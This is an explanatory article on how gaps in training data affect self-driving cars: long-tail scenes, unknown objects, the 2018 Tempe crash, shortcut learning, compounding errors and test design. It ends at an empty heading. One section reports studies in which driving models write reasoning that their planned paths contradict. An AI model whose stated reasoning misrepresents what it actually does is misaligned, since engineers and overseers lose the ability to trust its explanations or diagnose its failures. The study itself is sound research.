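# Gaps in the data that train self-driving cars, and their effects on driving and public trust

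## How a car learns to drive from data

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers once wrote most of that software by hand, but much of it now consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training process sets those numbers using examples of driving. These examples, called training data, are recordings from real roads and, increasingly, computer-generated scenes. The car may therefore drive badly in situations that are missing from its training data.

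People use "self-driving" for two different products. A driver-assistance system steers and controls the car's speed while a human watches the road, ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 5. A driverless robotaxi is Level 4, which means that it drives under stated conditions with nobody on board supervising. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international standard behind the scale, assigns levels by the role that the design gives to the human and the machine, so a Level 4 rating doesn't show that a system drives well. The difference between the levels matters for gaps in data because an attentive human can catch a Level 2 system's mistakes, while a robotaxi has nobody on board to do so.

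About 8,000 robotaxis now operate in 20 cities, with commercial services mainly in the United States and China, according to International Energy Agency figures in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Supervised assistance (Level 2) is far more common, and about half of the world's new cars in 2025 had it.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a car is travelling down a city street at 25 mph when a cyclist ahead swings out to pass a parked van. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) sets out the fixed order in which a car built from separate modules works. The perception module turns camera images, and in many cars readings from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), into a list that includes the cyclist 20 metres ahead, the van and the edges of the lane. The prediction module forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next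 several seconds. The planning module picks a path and a speed, perhaps slowing and then passing with a wide gap. A control layer converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Perception and prediction in a self-driving car are usually learned from data. Planning has traditionally used rules and formulas that engineers write, such as a minimum gap to a cyclist or an instruction to stop behind the line at a red light. Control uses equations of vehicle motion.

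This division makes faults easy to find, since an engineer can read the list and check whether the cyclist is on it. But each handover loses information. If the record for a cyclist has fields only for position and speed, the planner gets no information about the glance over the shoulder that would have warned a human driver. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss among the main reasons researchers looked for an alternative. Tesla had another reason. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

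An end-to-end model is one learned model that goes from sensor input to a driving plan. Early versions mapped a camera image straight to a steering command. Most recent ones still have internal parts, and Guan and colleagues complain that the term has become overloaded. Engineers train them all in the same way. When the model picks a bad path around a cyclist, an error signal travels backwards through every part and adjusts each one, including the part that describes the cyclist. If the cyclist's glance helps to predict the right path, the description can come to include it without anyone specifying that it matters.

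Some of these cars still use rules, though in a different part of the system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses sensor readings quickly, a slower vision-language model that interprets odd scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that turns both outputs into predictions and a path. Training signals pass through all three parts. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate layer, itself partly AI, then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing networks that go directly from raw sensor data to steering commands. Waymo says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, and the question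 remains open.

The dispute matters less for missing data than it seems, because all of these designs learn from examples. The choice of design does affect where a gap becomes visible. A detector that never trained on cargo bikes omits them from the object list, while in a single network the same gap may show up only as a bad path.

### One training example

Imitation learning means training a model to copy what human drivers did in recorded scenes. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, give a compact version of it. The input for one example is five frames from a front camera, covering about half a second, together with 1.6 seconds of the car's own past motion and its route or map. The target is the path that the human driver took over the next five seconds, stored as 50 small displacements, one for each tenth of a second. The error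 measures how far the model's predicted displacements lie from the recorded ones. In its simplest form:

error = (1/50) × Σ | predicted displacement − recorded displacement |

Take a car approaching a red light at 10 metres per second, so that it covers one metre in each tenth of a second. The human brakes steadily and comes to rest after five seconds and 25 metres. A model that predicts constant speed is 0.4 metres out on the step at the two-second mark, half a metre out per step on average, and ends 25 metres beyond the point where the human stopped. The training process changes the network's numbers slightly so that this error shrinks, then moves on to other examples. Qualcomm's training set held roughly 1.65 million frames. (Its full error formula also scores the predicted acceleration and heading.)

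The training target records how the car moved but not why. None of the 50 displacements shows that a light was red, and a model can reduce its error by relying on other cues. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fed blank images to an end-to-end planner called VAD. Its object detection collapsed, but its planned paths became only slightly worse, because VAD also received the car's current speed, which alone predicts most of what a car does next.

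A single recorded path is also a weak target because it shows only one reasonable choice. The driver behind the cyclist could have either waited or passed, and a model that chooses the one that wasn't recorded gets a large error even though its driving is sound. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of difficult scenes, therefore includes human ratings of three possible paths for each critical moment. Across 19 models that other teams submitted, closeness to the recorded path was only weakly correlated with these ratings.

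Developers rarely rely on imitation alone. Waymo once depended heavily on data from manual driving, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver, and the company also trains its software in simulation with rewards and penalties. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that imitation is a good starting point for normal driving but cannot by itself ensure safety when conditions change. One reason is that small errors can compound as the car moves away from the paths that humans drove. This does not show up in an open-loop test, which compares the model with a fixed recording, but it can in a closed-loop test, where the model's actions change what it encounters next.

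### Why common scenes get most of the weight

Training minimises the error averaged over all examples, so each kind of scene counts in proportion to how often it occurs. In the Qualcomm data, hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from rest about 2.8%. Suppose, with invented errors, that a model is off by 0.20 metres on ordinary frames and by 2.00 metres on hard-braking frames:

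average error = (0.985 × 0.20) + (0.015 × 2.00) = 0.227 metres

The braking error is ten times as large as the ordinary error but makes up only 13% of the total. Cutting the ordinary error by a tenth therefore improves the average about as much as cutting the braking error by two-thirds. A scene that appears in one frame in a million has almost no effect on the average.

The same imbalance makes weak models look better in tests than they are. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, consists of driving straight ahead. On this dataset, a planner that held its current speed and direction had an average error of 0.83 metres, while UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, had an error of 1.03 metres when it received no speed data. But the simple planner's paths hit the edge of the road 8.6% of the time, compared with 1.9% for UniAD's.

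Engineers can give rare examples extra weight. Sudhakar and colleagues multiplied the influence of braking and launching frames by up to 15, then rescaled all the weights so that they still averaged one. This alone modestly reduced the three-second position error in scenes with traffic lights or stop lines, from 0.274 to 0.264 metres. They acknowledge that weighting cannot help with a behaviour that is absent from the recordings.

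### What the data should contain

Whether the training data has a gap depends on where the car is supposed to drive. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (places, roads, weather, speeds) in which an automated car is designed to drive, in line with the definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). It can be as narrow as the example in Standardland's *ODD*, a vehicle that drives only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. In San Antonio, Waymo serves the airport and parts of the city inside one ring road and stays off highways, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

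Even a narrow domain produces many different scenes and scenarios. A scene is the road situation at one moment, and a scenario is how it unfolds over several seconds. The long tail consists of the many kinds of scene that are each rare but together common. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for long-tail scenes such as furniture on the road, a cyclist losing control, or a police officer or construction worker directing traffic. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million miles a week would encounter long-tail scenes on about 300 of them.

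An unseen scene, which researchers call out-of-distribution, is one unlike anything in the training data. Whether a scene is rare depends on how often it occurs on the road, while whether it is unseen depends on the particular dataset. For example, a snow-covered junction is routine in Oslo but unseen for a model trained only on recordings from Phoenix. Because no two camera images are identical, being unlike the training data is a matter of degree.

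Completeness and representativeness describe the dataset as a whole. A dataset is complete to the degree that it contains every kind of case the operational design domain can produce, and representative to the degree that cases appear in it as often as they do on the road. The two can differ widely, as an invented domain with just five kinds of scene shows. Dataset A is a typical random draw of 1,000 scenes from the road, and dataset B holds 200 scenes of each kind.

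| Kind of scene | Share on the road | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 90% | 900 | 200 |
| Stopping at a junction | 9% | 90 | 200 |
| Passing roadworks | 0.9% | 9 | 200 |
| Officer directing traffic | 0.09% | 1 | 200 |
| Flooded road | 0.01% | 0 | 200 |

Dataset A is representative but incomplete, because it has no example of the flooded road. The sampling was sound, but a random sample of this size misses the flooded road about nine times in ten. Dataset B is complete, but its mix of situations is very different from that of real driving. A model can learn from Dataset B what to do at a flood, but a failure rate measured on it would be misleading until someone adjusted it for how often each situation really occurs.

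Training datasets don't always reflect how often situations occur on the road. *nuReasoning* (2026), for example, contains 20,000 clips selected for their difficulty, so by design it doesn't represent ordinary driving. Its coverage of rare situations is also uneven, because work zones make up a large part of the dataset.

The completeness of training data also changes when the car's operating domain changes. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars had driven into work zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. While the pause lasts, its robotaxi service does not have to handle freeway work zones, so the training data has fewer cases to cover even though no recordings have been added.

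### Poor judgement and unpredictable behaviour

A car's judgement can be observed only through its motion. A car shows poor judgement when it takes a path or speed that a competent human driver would not choose in the same scene. Regulators have adopted a similar standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes UN rules that require automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver.

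Raters for Xu and colleagues gave each path ten points to start with. They deducted two for a breach of safety or traffic law or for a late reaction, and one for needless braking or for inefficient driving such as hesitation. Sudhakar and colleagues counted two faults at traffic lights. In 7.3% of eligible frames, their baseline model's path crossed the stop line at a red light where the human had stayed behind it. In 3.2%, its predicted speed dropped almost to zero at a green light where the human had driven on. Reweighting, combined with explicit training on the state of the lights, reduced the first fault to 6.8% but increased the second to 3.9%.

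A separate complaint is that self-driving cars behave unpredictably. This can mean that a car does something for which other road users see no reason, such as braking hard on a clear road. It can also mean that a car responds differently to nearly identical scenes, which engineers can measure by replaying a scene in simulation with small changes and comparing the paths the car takes.

Neither label identifies a cause. A car that drives into a work zone may have trained on too few work zones, but a wrong rule about cones, a mislabelled recording, an outdated map or a mistake by staff could produce the same motion.

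## What a learned driver does in a scene its training left out

A neural network produces an output for every input, so a driving model still returns a path and a speed when it receives a scene missing from its training data. The output has the same format and arrives at the same rate as on an ordinary street. It is usually good when the scene is close to the recorded examples, but training does not determine what it will be for scenes further away. Unless engineers add a separate check for unseen scenes, the car keeps driving.

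The failures that follow have patterns. Researchers have reproduced several of them in controlled tests, and they start in different parts of the system.

### Objects outside the list of classes

A self-driving car's perception module usually contains an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class from a fixed list, such as car, pedestrian or bicycle. The detector proposes many boxes, often about a thousand, and scores each one against the classes on the list. It then discards every box whose best score falls below a threshold that engineers choose to suit the known classes.

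Suppose a camel walks onto the road and the detector has no class for camels. If the camel looks enough like something the detector does have a class for, its box passes the confidence threshold with the wrong label. Otherwise the detector discards the box, and the planner works from an object list without the camel. Training makes the second outcome more likely, because a detector learns to treat everything outside its classes as background.

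*Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations*, a 2024 paper on detecting unknown objects, shows a giraffe that older detectors labelled as a cow, a sheep, a dog or a horse. Detectors miss unknown objects more often than they mislabel them. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) took detectors trained on either 20 everyday classes or BDD100k, a dataset of road scenes, and added methods meant to flag unknown objects. They then tested them with photographs of objects from outside the training classes. When the objects resembled a known class, as a fox resembles a dog, the methods correctly flagged about 14% of them. They flagged between 3% and 9% of the least similar objects, and the detectors missed most of the rest. The similar objects were easier to find but also more likely to get a wrong label.

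These percentages do not carry over directly to a street, because the least similar photographs were general pictures given to detectors trained on roads. *CODA*, a 2022 dataset, is closer to street driving. It holds 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects in each, such as a dog crossing the street. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall (roughly, the share of objects found) of at most 12.8% on it. Those detectors are now old, but any detector with a closed list can fail in the same two ways.

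### High confidence in a wrong label

A low confidence score would at least warn the rest of the system, but unknown objects often get high ones. Many networks turn raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of a class = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Take a detector with three classes and an unfamiliar object that gets raw scores of 6 for pedestrian, 2 for bicycle and 1 for car. The formula gives pedestrian a probability of about 98%. That figure means only that pedestrian fits far better than bicycle or car. It cannot show that none of the three fits, because the probabilities must add up to one across the list. If the object's unusual shape or texture makes all three raw scores half as large again, the probability of pedestrian rises to 99.7%, although nothing about the object has become more like a person. (Some detectors add a background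 class to the list, which gives a missed object a high probability of being nothing.)

Montoya and colleagues quote an earlier finding that detectors label unknown objects as known ones "often with very high confidence". A planner that slows the car when confidence drops would not slow it for these objects.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The best-documented case of unstable labels is the crash in which a self-driving test car first killed a pedestrian. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo operated by Uber struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the event in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

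Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to assign a likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was normally expected to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed.

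| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
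| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was roughly 110 metres away. She was crossing the road the whole time, but the software discarded its record of her movement each time it changed her label, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the road. It never labelled her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from observed movement, and only while it kept the pedestrian label.

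The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber had added a delay to guard against false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking system while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

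Only part of this failure looks like a gap in data. A person pushing a bicycle partly fits two classes, and more examples might have made the label more consistent. But the discarded positions, the missing goal and the braking delay came from rules that engineers had written. More driving on the same road would probably not have corrected those rules, since Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

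### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also fail in a new scene because it learned the right action from the wrong cue. In most recordings of a car stopping at a red light, other cars are stopping too. The rule "stop when the cars around you stop" therefore fits the data almost as well as "stop when the light is red", and a low training error doesn't show which one the model learned. At an empty junction with a red light, the first rule gives the model no cue to stop. Researchers call this shortcut learning or, in imitation learning, causal confusion.

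*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that receives images of the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. But when the model drives, it never starts braking, because it brakes only if the light is already on and the light comes on only when it brakes.

They tested the idea by training networks to copy experts at simple tasks, including the video game Pong. In one version, a small number on the screen showed the expert's previous move. The network that saw this number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings held back from training, but it scored worse when it played the game. An expert's next move is often the same as the last, so repeating the last move is a good prediction. When the network plays, the number shows the network's own last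 move, so the network can keep repeating a mistake.

De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier driving results from a realistic video game. A model that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't. When the two models drove, the one given the path covered about half the distance (145 versus 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

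Recordings alone often cannot show which cue matters. Finding out requires changing one thing and leaving the rest alone, for example by switching the dashboard light on and checking whether the expert brakes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies this principle in a driving test of 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes one thing about it, such as the type of obstacle.

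Seven learned models drove both the standard and the changed routes, and their success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the changed ones. TransFuser++, the best model on the changed routes, completed 78.5% of the standard routes and 61.1% of the changed ones. The changed routes were drivable, since a rule-based program completed 95.3% of them. That program had access to exact object positions, and the researchers had extended it to cover the new scenarios.

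The individual pairs show which cues the models had learned. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 100 on a combination of driving quality and success rate. On routes past a construction site, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing, although the obstruction was still there. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the sign stayed but the cones were gone. PlanT receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its failure. It had learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where cones usually stand.

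Scores fell most when the training data had rarely shown the right response, by an average of 54% among the four strongest models. In one scenario, a group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane, and the car should follow slowly or pass safely. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, dropped from a score of 98 to 20 and collided in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a nonexistent car or cyclist ahead. In another scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores dropped from about 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar measured the wall directly.

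The models did much better when an unfamiliar object required a response they had already learned. Scores fell by only 7% on average when scenes had animals in place of pedestrians or stickers and snow on stop signs. Two of the models reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, whose upright legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

These are research models in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the numbers apply to real roads. But the weakness is well known. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, a 2025 paper on end-to-end driving, calls causal confusion a persistent challenge and lists earlier remedies, such as randomly withholding the car's past motion during training.

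### Small errors that grow

A car can also steer itself into a scene its training left out. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so most recordings are made from there. If a model steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera image comes from a position with fewer recorded examples. The model's next error is then likely to be larger, which moves the car to a position with even fewer examples.

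Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the probability that the model makes a mistake in one step when it is in situations that the human driver recorded, and let T be the number of steps in the drive. Then:

expected mistakes by the model ≤ expected mistakes by the human + T² × ε

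For a drive of 100 steps and an error probability of 0.0001, the extra term is 100² × 0.0001 = 1, or up to one additional mistake per drive. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the figure would be 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller. At ten steps a second, the drive lasts ten seconds. Doubling its length to 200 steps raises the limit from one additional mistake to four.

The square comes from multiplying the number of chances to make a first mistake by the number of wrong steps that mistake can cause. The model has 100 chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of 0.0001. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that the model gets every remaining step wrong, which makes up to 100 wrong steps in total.

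The formula gives a ceiling and does not predict how a particular car will perform, though Ross and colleagues note that some problems do show growth with the square of T. Growth is roughly linear if a human could recover from the model's mistakes within a few steps and the model is accurate in the situations that its own driving produces. They achieve this accuracy with a method called DAgger, in which the model drives, an expert gives the right action for the situations it reaches, and engineers retrain the model with those examples added to its training data. A real car can easily correct a small drift within its lane, but a car that has driven into a closed work zone may be somewhere that hardly any human driver has recorded.

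### What open-loop tests miss

An open-loop test hides this growth because it returns the model to the human's path at every frame. Suppose a model's steering puts the car 5 centimetres too far to the right at each step. An open-loop test reports an error of 5 centimetres every time. In a closed-loop test the errors can add up, leaving the car a metre out of place after 20 steps, or two seconds. Open-loop tests also reward shortcuts based on the car's own past motion, since that motion always comes from a competent human. The other road users are recordings, so they do not react if the model cuts in front of them.

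Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, compared closed-loop CARLA scores for SimLingo's drives with the usual open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and an expert's path. The correlation was −0.45, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. Distance accounted for only about 20% of the variation in closed-loop scores. Their own measure, which accepts several reasonable manoeuvres, had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop scores and accounted for about 35% of the variation.

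Closed-loop tests can also include other drivers who behave dangerously. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a November 2026 paper, describes generated scenarios in which another car brakes in the planner's path but a collision is still avoidable. A learned planner called Flow Planner failed in 58% of these runs, compared with 9% in the original scenarios. Another, Diffusion Planner, failed in 15%, compared with 2%. In every failure, the planner collided with the braking car and was at fault.

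A closed-loop test that repeats the training scenarios is still a poor measure of how a driver handles unseen scenes. PlanT 2.0 has a driving score of 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, an established closed-loop test that largely repeats training scenarios, but it scored 73.3 on the changed routes in *Fail2Drive*. Closed-loop results also depend on how realistic the simulator's images and road users are, an uncertainty that recordings of real streets don't have.

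### Why the outcome is hard to predict

An engineer who knows these mechanisms still cannot tell what a particular car will do in a new scene, partly because driving software turns continuous scores into yes-or-no decisions. If the detector's threshold is 0.50, an object that scores 0.51 is on the planner's list but drops off if its score falls to 0.49 a moment later. A shadow or a slightly different angle can cause that change. Familiar objects usually score well above the threshold, so small changes do not matter. The changing labels in Tempe and PlanT's fall from 100 to 0 without cones show how a modest change in the input can produce a completely different plan.

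Many different networks can fit the same recordings almost equally well. They give similar outputs near the training examples but can give different ones elsewhere. Which network a company ends up with depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from and the order of the examples. Retraining a model with new data can therefore improve or worsen its behaviour in scenes unrelated to that data. A good result in a rare scene with one software version is only weak evidence of how the next version will handle it.

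Six months after the crash, Uber simulated the event with a newer version of its software. Engineers had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. According to the NTSB, the new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It would have started braking more than four seconds before that impact and avoided the collision.

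### Forecasting rare movements

Prediction modules have their own long tail of rare cases, because a clearly visible car can still do something unusual. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 AI conference paper by Rao, Wang and colleagues, presents SAML, a forecasting model designed for such cases. SAML predicts several possible paths for each road user, and the test counts only the best of five. On the nuScenes dataset, its average error was 1.18 metres over all cases and 6.21 metres over its worst 1%. By the end of the forecast, the error in those worst cases was 14.72 metres, or several car lengths.

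Rao and colleagues chose the worst 1% of cases separately for each model by its own errors, so the error on those cases was bound to be high, and a case can be hard to forecast without being rare. Comparisons between models are more informative. UniTraj had a slightly lower error than SAML over all cases (1.15 metres) but a clearly higher one on its worst 1% (7.84 metres). Someone choosing by the overall average would have picked the model with the larger worst errors.

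Training SAML on half the data raised its overall error by 10% and its error on the worst 1% of cases by 26%.

In one of SAML's failures, a car reverses along a two-way road and the model forecasts that it will drive forwards, as nearly all cars do. In another, a car stands at an angle, as if it were about to back into a parking space. SAML detects that the situation is unusual and forecasts that the car will reverse, but the car moves forwards slightly to adjust its position.

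### When the stated reasoning and the path disagree

Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Developers hope this will help in rare scenes, where a model could work out what to do from general knowledge. The written reasoning would also give engineers a record to read after a failure. Both benefits depend on the model basing its path on the reasoning it wrote.

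Wagner and colleagues tested ten models on KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios that they recorded in south-western Germany over two years. They selected scenes with road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, darkness and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Some of the models were built for driving, some for robots in general, and some for general use, such as GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model received camera images, the car's past path and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". It then described the situation, stated how it would steer and accelerate, and gave a path for the next five seconds.

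A small language model then extracted the steering and acceleration from each text, both for the first three seconds and for the last two. The researchers compared these four actions with the ones the path implied. They also scored the path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert. A safe path that ignores the instruction gets about 4.

| Model | All four stated actions match the path | Path score | Stated actions better than the path, when they disagree |
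|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 38% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 61% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 76% |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 86% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 80% |

Even the most consistent model, Cosmos-Reason2, contradicted at least one of its stated actions in half of the scenarios. In a typical contradiction, the text correctly describes a closure on the right of the lane and lists slowing down and steering left as the next actions, but the path that follows continues straight ahead at the same speed.

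In most of the models, the text was better than the path. When the researchers fed the stated actions into a simple mathematical model of a car, the resulting paths scored higher than the original ones for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were the best planners in the study, Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5, whose original paths were usually better than their stated actions.

Wagner and colleagues then removed the reasoning from four models. Scores hardly changed; Alpamayo 2's went from 5.06 to 5.10. When they made the Alpamayo models produce nonsensical reasoning, most of the paths remained sensible. So the text has little influence on where the car goes, at least in these models. Errors by the classifier that labels the text could account for some of the disagreement, but it was right about 95% of the time in a test on reworded actions in three languages. The study is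 also open-loop, so it does not show how often a contradiction would lead to a crash.

*More Than Meets the Eye?*, a 2025 study of vision-language driving models, also found that the models' plans followed shortcuts in their input text and bypassed their own correct reasoning. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, a November 2026 paper, cites a test called CausalDriveBench, in which models that answered more questions about causes correctly were no better at predicting paths. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a car will act on its sensible explanation of an unusual scene.

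### What broad pretraining changes

The strongest evidence against pessimism here comes from models trained on much more than driving. Many newer driving models start from a network already trained on huge collections of images and text from the internet, a stage engineers call pretraining. Such a model may have learned about flooded streets or loose horses in pretraining even if its driving data included neither.

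Wagner and colleagues tested all their models on KITScenes LongTail without further training on it. UniAD, an older end-to-end model that does not write out its reasoning, scored 3.29, and its paths were on average 10.9 metres from the expert's. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 and averaged 2.5 metres from the expert's path. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also beat UniAD, with scores above 4 and distances of about 4 metres, although neither had driving-specific training and both received only a single front-camera image.

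Wagner and colleagues present this as an advantage of models that can reason. But removing the reasoning made little difference to the Alpamayo models, so the breadth of their training is a more likely explanation. The newer models may also differ from UniAD in size and in the amount of driving data used to train them, and the study does not separate these effects.

Pretraining does not help every model. Molmo2-ER scored 2.15, well below UniAD. SimLingo also starts from a pretrained vision-language model, and in *Fail2Drive* its combined score fell by 23% on the changed routes, while TransFuser++'s fell by 16.5%. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.5 on KITScenes LongTail, the score given to a path that resembles none of the reference manoeuvres, good or bad.

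Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which scenes were missing from a model's training. A team can search its own driving recordings for flooded streets, but Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace all the data used to train a large pretrained model. If a car uses such a model, a scene's absence from the driving data is a reason to test the car in that scene, which it may or may not handle well.

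## Writing down what the data must cover

A team can search its recordings for flooded streets only if someone has thought to look for them. Anyone who builds or judges a driving dataset therefore first writes down what it must contain, beginning with the operational design domain.

### From a domain to a list

A description such as "city roads, day and evening, no snow" is too vague to check against a dataset. Engineers break it into attributes and give each one a range or a set of values. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, a 2025 paper by Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues from Bosch and the University of Kassel, includes part of a table of these attributes for pedestrian detection. Time of day runs from 6 am to 6 pm, the weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the distance to the pedestrian has a minimum and a maximum. One value from each row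 makes a combination, such as 5 pm, rainy and 30 metres.

The list also needs scenarios, because the same rainy street is easy when the pedestrian waits and hard when the pedestrian runs. Finally, each entry needs a minimum number of examples. Coverage is the share of entries that meet their minimum. If a list has 1,000 entries and the dataset has enough examples of 850, coverage is 85%.

That figure depends on the list as much as on the data, since deleting the 150 missing entries would raise it to 100%. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) partly guards against this by measuring a set of scenarios twice, once against the domain and once against the driving recordings. If the domain description doesn't mention horse riders but the recordings contain several, the scenarios can cover the whole domain as written, but comparing them with the recordings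 will show that something is missing.

### Ten attributes, ten million combinations

Take a modest list of ten attributes with five values each. The number of combinations is:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Adding one other road user with five possible behaviours raises this to 48.8 million combinations, and adding a second raises it to 244 million. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations, such as fresh snow at 35°C, but millions remain. Collecting 200 examples of each combination would take almost two billion scenes even before adding these road users.

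A common way to shrink the task is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. Each scene contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair at least once, and 5,000 scenes can include each pair 200 times (1,125 × 200 / 45 = 5,000).

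The saving depends on most failures needing only one or two unusual conditions. A detector might find a pedestrian under any one or two of darkness, rain and oncoming headlights, but miss the same person under all three. Ten attributes with five values each produce 15,000 such three-way combinations, and 40 scenes can contain at most 4,800 of them. Engineers can require three-way combinations for attributes that are likely to interact, such as light and weather, and only pairs for the rest.

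Teams can also rank entries by risk, which combines how often an event happens with how much harm it does. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that rare but severe events can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. In a made-up example, a scrape that causes 1 unit of harm every 10,000 miles adds as much risk per mile as a crash that causes 1,000 units every 10 million miles. A team that ranked by frequency alone would drop the crash from its list.

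A third option is to declare that the car will not drive in certain conditions. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, 2024) describes how to narrow a domain by identifying and excluding its unsafe areas. If snow is excluded, the car does not have to drive in it but still has to recognise it when it falls.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the life of a dataset

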